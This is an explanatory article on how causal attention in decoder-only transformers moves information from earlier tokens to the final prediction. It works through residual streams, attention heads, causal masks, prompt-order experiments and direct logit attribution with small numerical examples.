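# How causal attention carries the influence of earlier tokens to the final prediction in decoder-only transformers

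## How a decoder-only transformer predicts the next token

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. To write a whole answer, the model runs repeatedly. After each run, a small program chooses one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The name "decoder-only" comes from machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Later language models kept only the decoder.

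### Tokens and embeddings

The model works on tokens rather than words. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and spaces. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the toy prompt "refund order please" for a customer-service agent. If we treat each word as one token, the prompt has three positions, and we write $t$ for the final one, position 3.

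For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that it learned in training. In the original transformer $d$ was 512, and in large models it can reach tens of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal's toy example uses $d = 2$, which is small enough to do the arithmetic by hand.

The embedding of "order" is the same in every text, whether the word means a purchase or a command. Likewise, the vector at position 3 initially represents only "please". A sensible prediction of the next token has to depend on "refund", so the model must carry information about that word from position 1 to position 3.

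### The residual stream

Between the embeddings and the prediction lies a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-3 and 96 in the largest. Each layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feedforward network). Throughout the stack the model keeps one running vector at each position. Every component computes something from that vector and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and the name has stuck. At the final position, after the last layer, it is

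$$x_t = e_t + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} o_t^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m_t^{\ell}$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding, $o_t^{\ell,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ added, and $m_t^{\ell}$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ added. Some researchers simplify further by training small models that have no MLPs. In such a model, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) sets out, the stream is just the embeddings plus the head outputs.

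Layers only add to the stream, so they can remove something only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. The terms in this sum also depend on each other. A head in layer 10 computes its output from a stream that already contains everything layers 1 to 9 added, so the sum gives the stream's exact value but doesn't fully explain what caused what.

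The MLP is the simpler of the two parts of a layer. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix:

$$m_t = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, \hat{x}_t)$$

In the original design, $W_{\text{in}}$ widened the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, $g$ set the negative ones to zero, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brought the result back to 512. The model applies the MLP, in the words of Vaswani and colleagues, "to each position separately and identically", so the MLP at position 3 receives only the vector at position 3. Newer designs also process each position separately. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a "mixture of experts" in place of the single MLP, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks.

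The hat on $\hat{x}_t$ means the vector has been normalised. Current models rescale the stream before each attention part and each MLP, and once more after the last layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For the vector (3, 1), the root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+1)/2} \approx 2.24$, which gives (1.34, 0.45). The vector (6, 2) gives the same result because normalisation discards length. A component that adds a very large vector to the stream therefore shrinks the other components' share of the next component's input.

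Normalisation, like the MLP, uses only the vector at its own position. Everything in it except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which an analyst can fold into the neighbouring matrices. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that holding the divisor at its value for a given input makes the whole operation linear plus a constant.

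*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a work on tracing which parts of a prompt an output uses, states that attention is the only operation in a decoder-only transformer that moves information from one position to another. So any information position 3 contains about "refund" came through an attention head.

This is true of the standard design, but some current models depart from it. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a module named Engram, which uses each run of two, three or four adjacent tokens to look up stored vectors. This gives a position some information about its immediate neighbours without attention.

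### One attention head

An attention part contains several heads that run side by side. At each position a head multiplies the normalised stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors:

$$q_t = W_Q\hat{x}_t, \qquad k_j = W_K\hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\hat{x}_j$$

Each attention head uses a query, keys and values. The query comes from the reading position $t$, and the keys and values come from the source positions $j$, which run from the first position up to and including $t$. The match between the query and the key at $j$ determines how much the head reads from $j$, and the value at $j$ is the content it reads.

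The match is a scaled dot product, $s(t,j) = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the typical score from growing with that length. If the entries of both vectors were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$. In the original transformer, $d_k = 64$, so a typical score would be around 8 in size before the division and about 1 after it. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large scores would stall training.

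The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$a(t,j) = \frac{\exp s(t,j)}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp s(t,i)}$$

The sum stops at $t$ because the causal mask removes all later positions.

With the numbers of Hydari and Iqbal, the query at "please" is (1, 0) and the keys at the three positions are (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (0.2, 0). The dot products are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.354, 0.707 and 0.141, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.31 for "refund", 0.44 for "order" and 0.25 for "please" itself. The values are (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), and their weighted average is

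$$0.31\,(0.1, 0.8) + 0.44\,(0.9, 0.2) + 0.25\,(0.3, 0.4) \approx (0.50, 0.44)$$

The averaged vector at position 3 now contains information from positions 1 and 2. In a real model, this vector has perhaps 64 or 128 entries, far fewer than the $d$ entries of the residual stream, so another matrix, $W_O$, maps it back to $d$ entries before the head adds it to the stream.

Since $W_O$ is linear, it makes no difference whether the head averages first and multiplies afterwards or the other way round:

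$$o_t^{h} = W_O^{h}\sum_{j \le t} a^{h}(t,j)\,W_V^{h}\hat{x}_j = \sum_{j \le t} a^{h}(t,j)\,W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,\hat{x}_j$$

The product $W_O^{h}W_V^{h}$ is the value-output (OV) matrix of head $h$, which determines what the head writes when it reads a position. The score can be rearranged similarly as $s(t,j) = \hat{x}_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\hat{x}_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the query-key (QK) matrix, which determines how much the head reads from each position. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so the matrices appear in the opposite order in their formulas.) No one runs a model with these products, because multiplying by such large matrices would be very wasteful. The usual three-vector description combines where a head reads with what it writes as a result, and the OV and QK matrices let us analyze the two separately.

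Of the components described so far, only the mask depends on token order. To represent position, Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each embedding. Many models now use rotary position encoding instead, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends on the distance between $t$ and $j$ as well as on their contents. The QK matrix then has a rotation between $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$, and position information need not enter the residual stream.

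Another common change is key-value sharing, or grouped-query attention, in which several heads use the same keys and values to save memory but keep separate queries. Each head also keeps its own $W_O^{h}$, so it still has its own OV matrix. *DeepSeek-V4* lists a version with eight sets of keys and values among the common configurations, but its own model uses a single set for all heads.

### Why the heads add up

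The sum for the residual stream has a separate term for each head, which may seem to conflict with the original description of the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" describes joining the heads' averages end to end into one long vector and multiplying that vector by one large output matrix, which appears to mix the heads together.

They do not, as Elhage and colleagues show in one line. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head. With two heads whose averages are $r^1$ and $r^2$,

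$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2$$

Suppose two heads have single-number averages, 2 and 3, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (0.5, 2). Multiplying the joined vector (2, 3) by the matrix gives (3.5, 6). Computing each head's contribution separately gives 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) and 3 × (0.5, 2) = (1.5, 6), which add up to the same result. Engineers prefer the joined form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. The separate form is useful for tracing influence because it shows what a particular head added at a particular position.

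### From the last vector to a probability

After the last layer the model normalises the stream at position $t$ and compares the result with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. For a candidate token $w$, write that vector as $u_w$ and call it the unembedding direction of $w$. The vectors $u_w$ together form the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The candidate's score, its logit, is the dot product

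$$z_w = u_w \cdot \hat{x}_t$$

to which some models add a learned constant for each token. Another softmax, this time over the vocabulary instead of over positions, turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose that for "refund order please" the final normalised vector is (1.0, 0.5). This is not the (0.50, 0.44) from the attention example, since in a real model many other heads, MLPs and layers would add to the stream before the end. Hydari and Iqbal give the toy agent a vocabulary of four tokens, each naming an action:

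| Candidate token | Unembedding direction | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.5 | 0.637 |
| escalate_case | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.35 | 0.202 |
| ask_clarify | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.142 |
| deny_request | (−1.0, 0.0) | −1.0 | 0.019 |

The logit of escalate_case includes a constant of 0.1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, while the logit of lookup_order being 1.15 higher than that of escalate_case makes lookup_order about 3.2 times as probable. The program that writes the answer may always take the most probable token or may draw one at random according to the probabilities.

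Some of the newest models depart from this description in further ways. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several residual streams at each position and remixes them at every layer, so an early head's output is reweighted on its way to the end instead of simply being added. Its attention also merges the keys and values of groups of neighbouring tokens, so for distant text a "source position" is a block of tokens. An extra term in the denominator of its softmax lets a head's weights sum to less than 1. These changes alter the formulas, but the basic structure is still recognisable, and most research on tracing influence concerns models closer to the standard form.

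In that standard form, the last step applies $u_w$ only to the vector at position $t$. Any contribution from "refund" and "order" to lookup_order's logit of 2.5 therefore reached position 3 through attention in one or more layers. For any candidate token, one can then ask how much of its logit at position $t$ comes from each earlier position.

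## What the causal mask allows and forbids

The causal mask, which keeps a head from reading later positions, works on the scores. Before the softmax, it replaces $s(t,j)$ with minus infinity wherever $j > t$, and since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. Here is one head on four tokens, with a row for each reading position and a column for each source position:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ 1.10 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0.69 & 0 & -\infty \\ 0.69 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{softmax}}\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}$$

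Everything above the diagonal is zero, which makes the matrix lower-triangular. The first position can only read itself.

The mask has to be applied before the softmax, or later tokens would still affect the output at earlier positions. If the model instead computed all four weights in row 2 and then deleted the last two, tokens 3 and 4 would still count toward the softmax denominator. With a score of 0 each, they would make it 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the two remaining weights would be 0.5 and 0.17 instead of 0.75 and 0.25.

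### Which states can reach the prediction

We can draw the model as a graph in which node $(\ell, i)$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with layer 0 for the embeddings. An edge runs from $(\ell-1, j)$ to $(\ell, i)$ whenever $j \le i$. Edges between different positions represent attention. The edge from a position to itself represents attention, the residual connection and the MLP.

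With $L$ layers, the prediction uses only node $(L, t)$. In a two-layer model that reads "refund order please", "refund" can get from $(0,1)$ to $(2,3)$ by three routes:

- through $(1,1)$, if it stays at its own position in layer 1 and "please" reads it in layer 2;
- through $(1,2)$, if "order" reads it first and passes it on;
- through $(1,3)$, if "please" reads it straight away in layer 1.

Nodes $(2,1)$ and $(2,2)$ have no outgoing edges, so the last-layer outputs of earlier positions do not affect this prediction. In the last layer, "please" uses only a key and a value from "refund", which that layer computes from the stream after layer 1. An earlier position affects the prediction only through the states it supplies to attention layers.

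Xu and colleagues proved that if no attention route leads from a position to $t$, a small change at that position has zero effect at $t$, and they checked the proof in Lean 4. Under the ordinary causal mask, every earlier position has a route to $t$, so this result rules out influence only from later positions. With a narrower mask, it can also rule out influence from some earlier positions.

### Earlier states do not change when new text arrives

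No edge runs from a later position to an earlier one, so the state at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, and adding token $i+1$ cannot change it. This allows key-value caching, in which the program running the model stores the keys and values of every past position at every layer and, for each new token, computes only that token's column of the graph.

Without a cache, a model writing 200 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt would process 1,000 positions for the first new token, 1,001 for the second, and so on up to 1,199, for a total of 219,900 positions. A cache reduces the total to 1,199. A model with bidirectional attention could not reuse cached states this way, because each new token would change the states of all earlier tokens.

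When a document comes before a question, the causal mask prevents the document's cached states from depending on the question, though the question's tokens can still attend to the document. Experiments have mostly found that this order works better, even though putting the question first would let the document's states depend on it.

### Question first or question last

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four multiple-choice tests in which each question comes with a passage. The models averaged 69.26% correct when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.54% when it came after, about the same as with no passage.

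Ok and Lee's explanation is that options placed before the passage have states that contain nothing about how well each option fits it. The final position can still read both, but it has to do all the comparing by itself. They tested this by changing what the options could see:

| Order and change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.26% |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.46% |
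| Passage last | 54.54% |
| Passage last, with option states copied in from the passage-first run | 60.49% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.76% |

The two repairs are good evidence that the options' states matter. The blocking result is harder to interpret, since accuracy fell well below the passage-last score. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models were never trained with such a mask.

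The results count against two other explanations for the gap. Five worked examples recovered only 3.1 points, though they should have closed the gap if the passage-last format were merely unfamiliar. The models also recited the options slightly better when the passage came last (94.7% against 93.5%), which is evidence that they didn't forget the options while reading it. The gap shrank to 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder attends in both directions, and nearly vanished in Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model with attention in both directions inside a block.

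The mask is probably not the only cause. Putting the options before the passage lowered the score by 22.4 points when the right answer was option A, but by 9.9 when it was option D, the option nearest the passage. The mask hides the passage from all four options equally, so distance or something like it must also contribute.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested how placing a question before or after an image affects a model's encoding of the image. The models they studied turn an image into hundreds of positions in the same sequence as the text. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they compared the states at the image positions with those from the image shown alone. When the question came after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and the difference from 1 came from the system prompt, which precedes the image. When the question came before the image, the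 similarity fell to 0.86 and the image states moved towards concepts in the question.

Accuracy on NaturalBench, which counts a group of related questions as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly, was nevertheless lower with the question first (27.0%) than with the question last (35.1%). The problem was that the final position attended less to the question when the image stood between them. Its attention to the question peaked at 0.068 in that order, compared with 0.148 when the question came last. Blocking this attention lowered accuracy by 5.6 points in the question-last order but did not change it in the question-first order, where the answer had hardly depended on that connection. Four of the five models tested showed the order effect; Gemma-3-27B did not.

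The causal mask allows a question to change how the text after it is encoded, but the size of this effect seems to vary. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that named a property before a word with prompts that named it afterwards, and measured how well a simple classifier could recover the property from the word's own states. Naming the property first improved recovery of word length by 0.089, with gains in all 16 models. For the word's last letter, the improvement was 0.021, and only 11 models showed a gain.

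### Giving the model the prompt twice

The causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones. A crude remedy is to write the whole prompt twice, so that each token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, using seven commercial models and 70 combinations of model and test. Repetition gave a significant gain in 47 combinations and a significant loss in none.

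Repeating the prompt helped most on tests designed to benefit from repetition. In one test, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Because the question comes after the names, the model can't use it when first processing them. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra positions alone do not explain the gains.

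The gains are smaller on ordinary tests. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the whole prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3%. Full repetition also doubles the cache and quadruples the attention computation for the prompt. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that a small added network predicts to be the most surprising gave an average of 68.3%.

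Repetition matters much less for models that reason before answering. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repetition produced 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Tokens that the model generates after the prompt can attend to all of it, and reasoning models often begin by restating the question. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) found that putting a restatement back into failed solutions to school mathematics problems raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models, but not in a base model without reasoning training. Ok and Lee found a gap of 11.84 points between the two orders in Gemini 3 Flash with its thinking turned off, which fell to 1.97 points when they asked for step-by-step work.

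### Why early positions learn to serve later ones

During training the model predicts the next token at every position, so the last-layer outputs that are useless for a later prediction each have a loss of their own. One might expect each position to learn only what helps its own prediction. The gradients work differently. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the weights as used at position $i$. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient of the average loss over $T$ tokens as follows:

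$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{own prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{later predictions}}\Big)$$

The second term exists because later positions read the keys and values from position $i$. Gradients from the losses at those positions flow back through attention and train the model to store information at position $i$ that reduces those losses.

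This leaves open whether models compute things early in order to help later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, described two possibilities. In pre-caching, a position computes something irrelevant to its own prediction because it will help a later one. With breadcrumbs, what helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradients from each position's loss to earlier positions. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute anything there for the benefit of later predictions.

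*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* compares ordinary training with myopic training, which blocks gradients from later tokens' losses to the computation at earlier positions. The first test was a synthetic task in which computing features in advance helps. With probability $p$, the correct output was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs, and otherwise it was the current input. The easy solution is for each position to compute the sine of its own input in the first layer so that later positions can sum these values. With $p = 1$, an ordinary two-layer model reached a loss of 0.0074, while the myopic one reached 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On real language, myopic training raised the loss only slightly for models the size of GPT-2, which suggests that the features they compute for the current token are also the ones useful for later tokens (the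 "breadcrumbs" hypothesis). The increase was greater in larger models such as Pythia 2.8B.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that tiny myopic models trained on simple children's stories ended with a much higher loss than ordinary ones (3.29 against 2.53). This is hard to reconcile with a gap in loss that grows with model size, though differences in data and training may account for it. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were as easy to recover from the myopic models, so simple syntax does not need pre-caching. Information about a token's place in the whole story did depend on pre-caching.

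Much of this is too simple to call planning. Rofin and colleagues also used a task in which the model must find which token most often followed "A". In a natural solution, each position stores in layer 1 whether its predecessor was "A", so that layer 2 can find the positions that follow an "A". This information is of no use at the position that stores it, and myopic models could not learn the task. Any circuit with two attention steps may need to store information for later positions in this way.

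Researchers can also often decode upcoming tokens from a position's state. Evidence from Gemma 2 2B favours breadcrumbs over planning as the explanation. Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions, relative to their influence on the next one, contributed less to this decoding than other features did.

Each token's state has to help predict the next token and also store information for later positions, and these two jobs may compete for capacity. Monea and colleagues tested this by adding a second, temporary position after each token to make the prediction, so that the token's own position only had to store information. The loss fell at all five model sizes they trained, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, and at the largest size it dropped from 2.458 to 2.390. A control that used the same extra computation without separating the two jobs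 reached 2.410, so the extra computation accounts for most of the gain and the separation for about 0.02.

### How the mask reveals order

Even without position encoding, the mask lets a model distinguish positions, because position 1 can attend to one token, position 2 to two, and so on. Suppose a head attends equally to every token the mask allows, and its value is 1 for a start-of-text token and 0 for any other. Its output at the first four positions is 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, so the output identifies each position's place in the text.

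Without position encoding, a single layer computes the same output at position 3 when tokens 1 and 2 are swapped. With two layers, the output can change, because after the first layer the state at position 2 contains information about token 1, while the state at position 1 contains none about token 2.

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of order information in Mistral-7B, which also has rotary position encoding. The model had to look up one entry in a list of 50 key-value pairs, and it did worst when the entry was in the middle. Only in layers up to layer 8, they cropped the mask so that the wanted entry's tokens could attend only to one another and the first token of the prompt. This should make the entry appear to be near the start.

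Attention to the entry in layers 15 to 20 rose wherever the entry was in the list, and so did accuracy. An entry in the middle received almost as much attention as one at the beginning. The experiment had not changed the mask or the position numbers in those later layers, so the effect must have reached them through the residual stream. For comparison, Yu and colleagues left the mask unchanged and, in every layer, gave the entry the position numbers of another place in the list. Using the last entry's numbers helped somewhat, while using the first entry's numbers hurt when the entry was actually near the end.

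Cropping also keeps the content of other entries out of the wanted one, which might make the wanted entry easier to find. Another test gives more direct evidence about order. Some dimensions of the residual stream rise or fall steadily with position. These dimensions changed sharply when Yu and colleagues stopped tokens 400 to 600 from attending to the first 400, but barely changed when they subtracted 200 from the same tokens' position numbers.

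### Narrower masks

Full causal attention gets expensive on long texts, so many models restrict it further. In a sliding-window layer, a position reads only itself and the $w-1$ positions before it, and every weight outside the window is zero. Text beyond the window can still arrive in stages. Each layer moves information back-to-front by at most $w-1$ places, so $L$ such layers can reach back

$$L\,(w-1)$$

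positions. With a window of 4 and three layers, the final position can depend on the nine positions before it and on nothing earlier. With a window of 1,024 and 24 layers, the limit is 24,552. Past that point lies what Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, calls under-reaching, a term from the study of graph networks for having too few layers for information to arrive. Even within the limit, distant information has to survive many hops through intermediate positions.

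A few layers with the full causal mask remove the limit, since each can attend to the whole text. Google's Gemma 4-E4B mixes sliding-window and full-attention layers, as Widjaja and colleagues note. In tracing, a token outside the window has no direct contribution through a sliding-window head at the final position, though it may contribute through other layers.

Sparse attention also limits each position to some of the earlier ones, but the selection can depend on content. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in 2025, has a small module that uses little compute to score all earlier positions, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The edges of the attention graph therefore differ between prompts. A token can also affect the prediction without the main attention reading it, if its presence changes whether another token is selected.

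### Layers without attention weights

State-space layers do away with the list of keys and values. They keep a state of fixed size and update it at each token. With single numbers in place of vectors,

$$h_i = a_i h_{i-1} + b_i x_i, \qquad y_i = c_i h_i$$

where $x_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$, $h_i$ its running state and $y_i$ its output. Substituting each state into the next shows what the third output contains:

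$$y_3 = c_3\,(a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3)$$

If every $a$ is 0.5 and every $b$ and $c$ is 1, the three inputs get coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Computing the coefficients for every position gives a lower-triangular matrix, as the causal mask does. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) describes this as an implicit attention matrix for Mamba, a widely used family of state-space models. Mamba never computes this matrix when it runs, and the matrix's rows need not sum to 1. Mamba also applies a nonlinear function to neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, so one can only approximate each token's contribution to the output unless one retrains the model without that function.

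In Mamba the coefficients depend on the tokens. If token 3 sets $a_3$ to 0.1 instead of 0.5, the coefficients of the first two inputs drop to 0.05 and 0.1, which removes most of the earlier inputs' contribution. Xu and colleagues point out that this effect does not depend on how much a later position takes from token 3 itself.

Linear attention works similarly. It drops the softmax, so the layer can add each $v_i k_i^{\top}$ to one running matrix and multiply that matrix by the current query. Gated versions also let the matrix decay. In a hybrid model, the softmax attention weights therefore show only part of the influence between positions, because a token can affect the final position through the other layers even if every softmax head gives it almost no weight.

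Ok and Lee ran their question-order test on Qwen3-Next, an open hybrid of gated linear attention and softmax attention, and on FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention layers. Placing the passage last lowered FalconMamba's score by 18.5 points on average and Qwen3-Next's by 20.1 points on the logic test LogiQA. These drops were at least as large as those of ordinary transformers. Both models process text from left to right, so they encode options that come before the passage without any information from it.

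## What each earlier position adds to a logit

The output $o_t^h$ of head $h$ at the final position is a sum with one term for each source position, so its effect on a logit splits the same way. Write $p_j^h = W_O^hW_V^h\hat{x}_j$ for the projected value of position $j$, the vector it would add if it received all of the head's attention. Taking the dot product with the unembedding direction of a candidate token $w$ gives

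$$u_w \cdot o_t^h = \sum_{j \le t} c_w^h(j), \qquad c_w^h(j) = a^h(t,j)\,\big(u_w \cdot p_j^h\big)$$

The number $c_w^h(j)$ is the direct contribution of position $j$ to the logit of $w$ through head $h$. Computing such contributions is called direct logit attribution.

The method takes the attention weights as given and does not explain why they have the values they do. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one that records the weights and a second that uses those recorded weights whatever the input. With the weights frozen, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so it can be split exactly into a contribution from each position.

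Suppose a head at $t$ reads four positions:

| Position | Attention weight | Projected value along $u_w$ | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −2.0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.91 |

Position 1 gets most of the attention but adds almost nothing to the logit, because its projected value has only a small component along $u_w$. Position 2 adds more than the head's total because position 3 subtracts 0.20. Percentage shares are therefore awkward, because position 2's would be 110% and position 3's would be −22%.

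The total direct contribution of position $j$ to a logit is the sum of its contributions through all heads in all layers. In later layers, the vector at position $j$ also contains information from earlier tokens, so this sum measures the contribution of the position rather than of its token alone.

### The rest of the logit

Leaving out biases for now, the whole logit is

$$z_w = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big(u_w \cdot e_t + \sum_{\ell,h}\sum_{j \le t} a^{\ell,h}(t,j)\; u_w \cdot p_j^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} u_w \cdot m_t^{\ell}\Big)$$

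where $\sigma_t$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, and $u_w$ has absorbed the other, linear parts of that normalisation. With $\sigma_t = 2$, every contribution in the table would halve.

Because $\sigma_t$ depends on the whole stream, analysts usually hold it fixed at its value from the run. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this practice as widely applied. The contributions still add up exactly to the logit, but they are not the changes that removing each component would produce.

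Suppose the final residual stream is (3, 1), with a root mean square of 2.24, and one head contributed (2, 0) of it. Two candidate tokens have unembedding directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the divisor fixed at 2.24, the head contributes 0.89 to the first logit and 0 to the second. Removing the head leaves (1, 1), which has a root mean square of 1, so the logits change from 1.34 and 0.45 to 1 and 1. The head therefore raised the first logit by 0.34 and lowered the second by 0.55. It lowered the second logit despite writing nothing along that direction, because it increased the root mean square by which both components are divided.

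Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 stretches of text. On average, the fixed-divisor figure differed from the real direct effect by 49% of that effect's typical size. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, which slightly increased the models' loss and reduced the error to zero.

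An error of 49% may be less serious than it sounds, because people usually want a ranking. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared projections with measured direct effects for a few neurons and found that they differed only in magnitude. However, Baroni and colleagues found no consistent ratio between the two across examples, so no single correction factor would work for all of them. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) argue in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that, in newer models with RMSNorm, the normalisation acts approximately like a common rescaling at each step, which would leave rankings mostly unchanged.

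Biases are easier to handle. If a head's values include a bias $b_V$, every source position supplies the same extra vector $W_O b_V$, and because the attention weights sum to 1, the head adds that vector wherever it attends. An analyst can list this constant separately or divide it among the positions in proportion to their attention. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) divides it, for GPT-2 and similar models. Both methods give the same total, but if the constant adds 0.5 logits, dividing it gives position 1 in the table an extra 0.30 that has nothing to do with its content.

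The MLP outputs at $t$ cannot be attributed to a single source position. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to a stream that already mixes contributions from many positions. Suppose a neuron outputs $g(a + b - 1)$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero, $a$ comes from position 1 and $b$ comes from position 2. If both are 1, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either input brings the output to 0, so each position seems responsible for the full amount, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the 1 between them. Direct logit attribution does not divide the MLP terms among source positions.

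This leftover can matter a great deal. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 Small could still do a simple name-completion task when they disabled any one MLP after the first layer, but not when they disabled all of these MLPs together.

An early head, say in layer 5, can likewise have a direct contribution of zero even if the prediction depends on it, because the vector it writes may have no component along $u_w$ until a later MLP converts it. A later head at $t$ can also amplify or cancel that vector. A tuned lens, which is a learned linear map for each layer, can correct for some of this but not for the MLPs' nonlinearity. When Gema and colleagues applied one to Gemma-3-27B, most high-scoring heads were still in the later layers, but the list now included two heads in layer 11 that the plain projection had ranked too low.

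### Comparing two candidates

Since only differences between logits affect the probabilities, a large contribution to one logit may make no difference to the prediction. A better target is often the difference between the logits of $w$ and some rival $f$. Position $j$ contributes to it

$$c_{w-f}^h(j) = a^h(t,j)\,(u_w - u_f)\cdot p_j^h$$

Suppose the projected values in the four-position example score 0.1, 3.8, −3.0 and 0.2 along $u_f$:

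| Position | Contribution to $w$ | Contribution to $f$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

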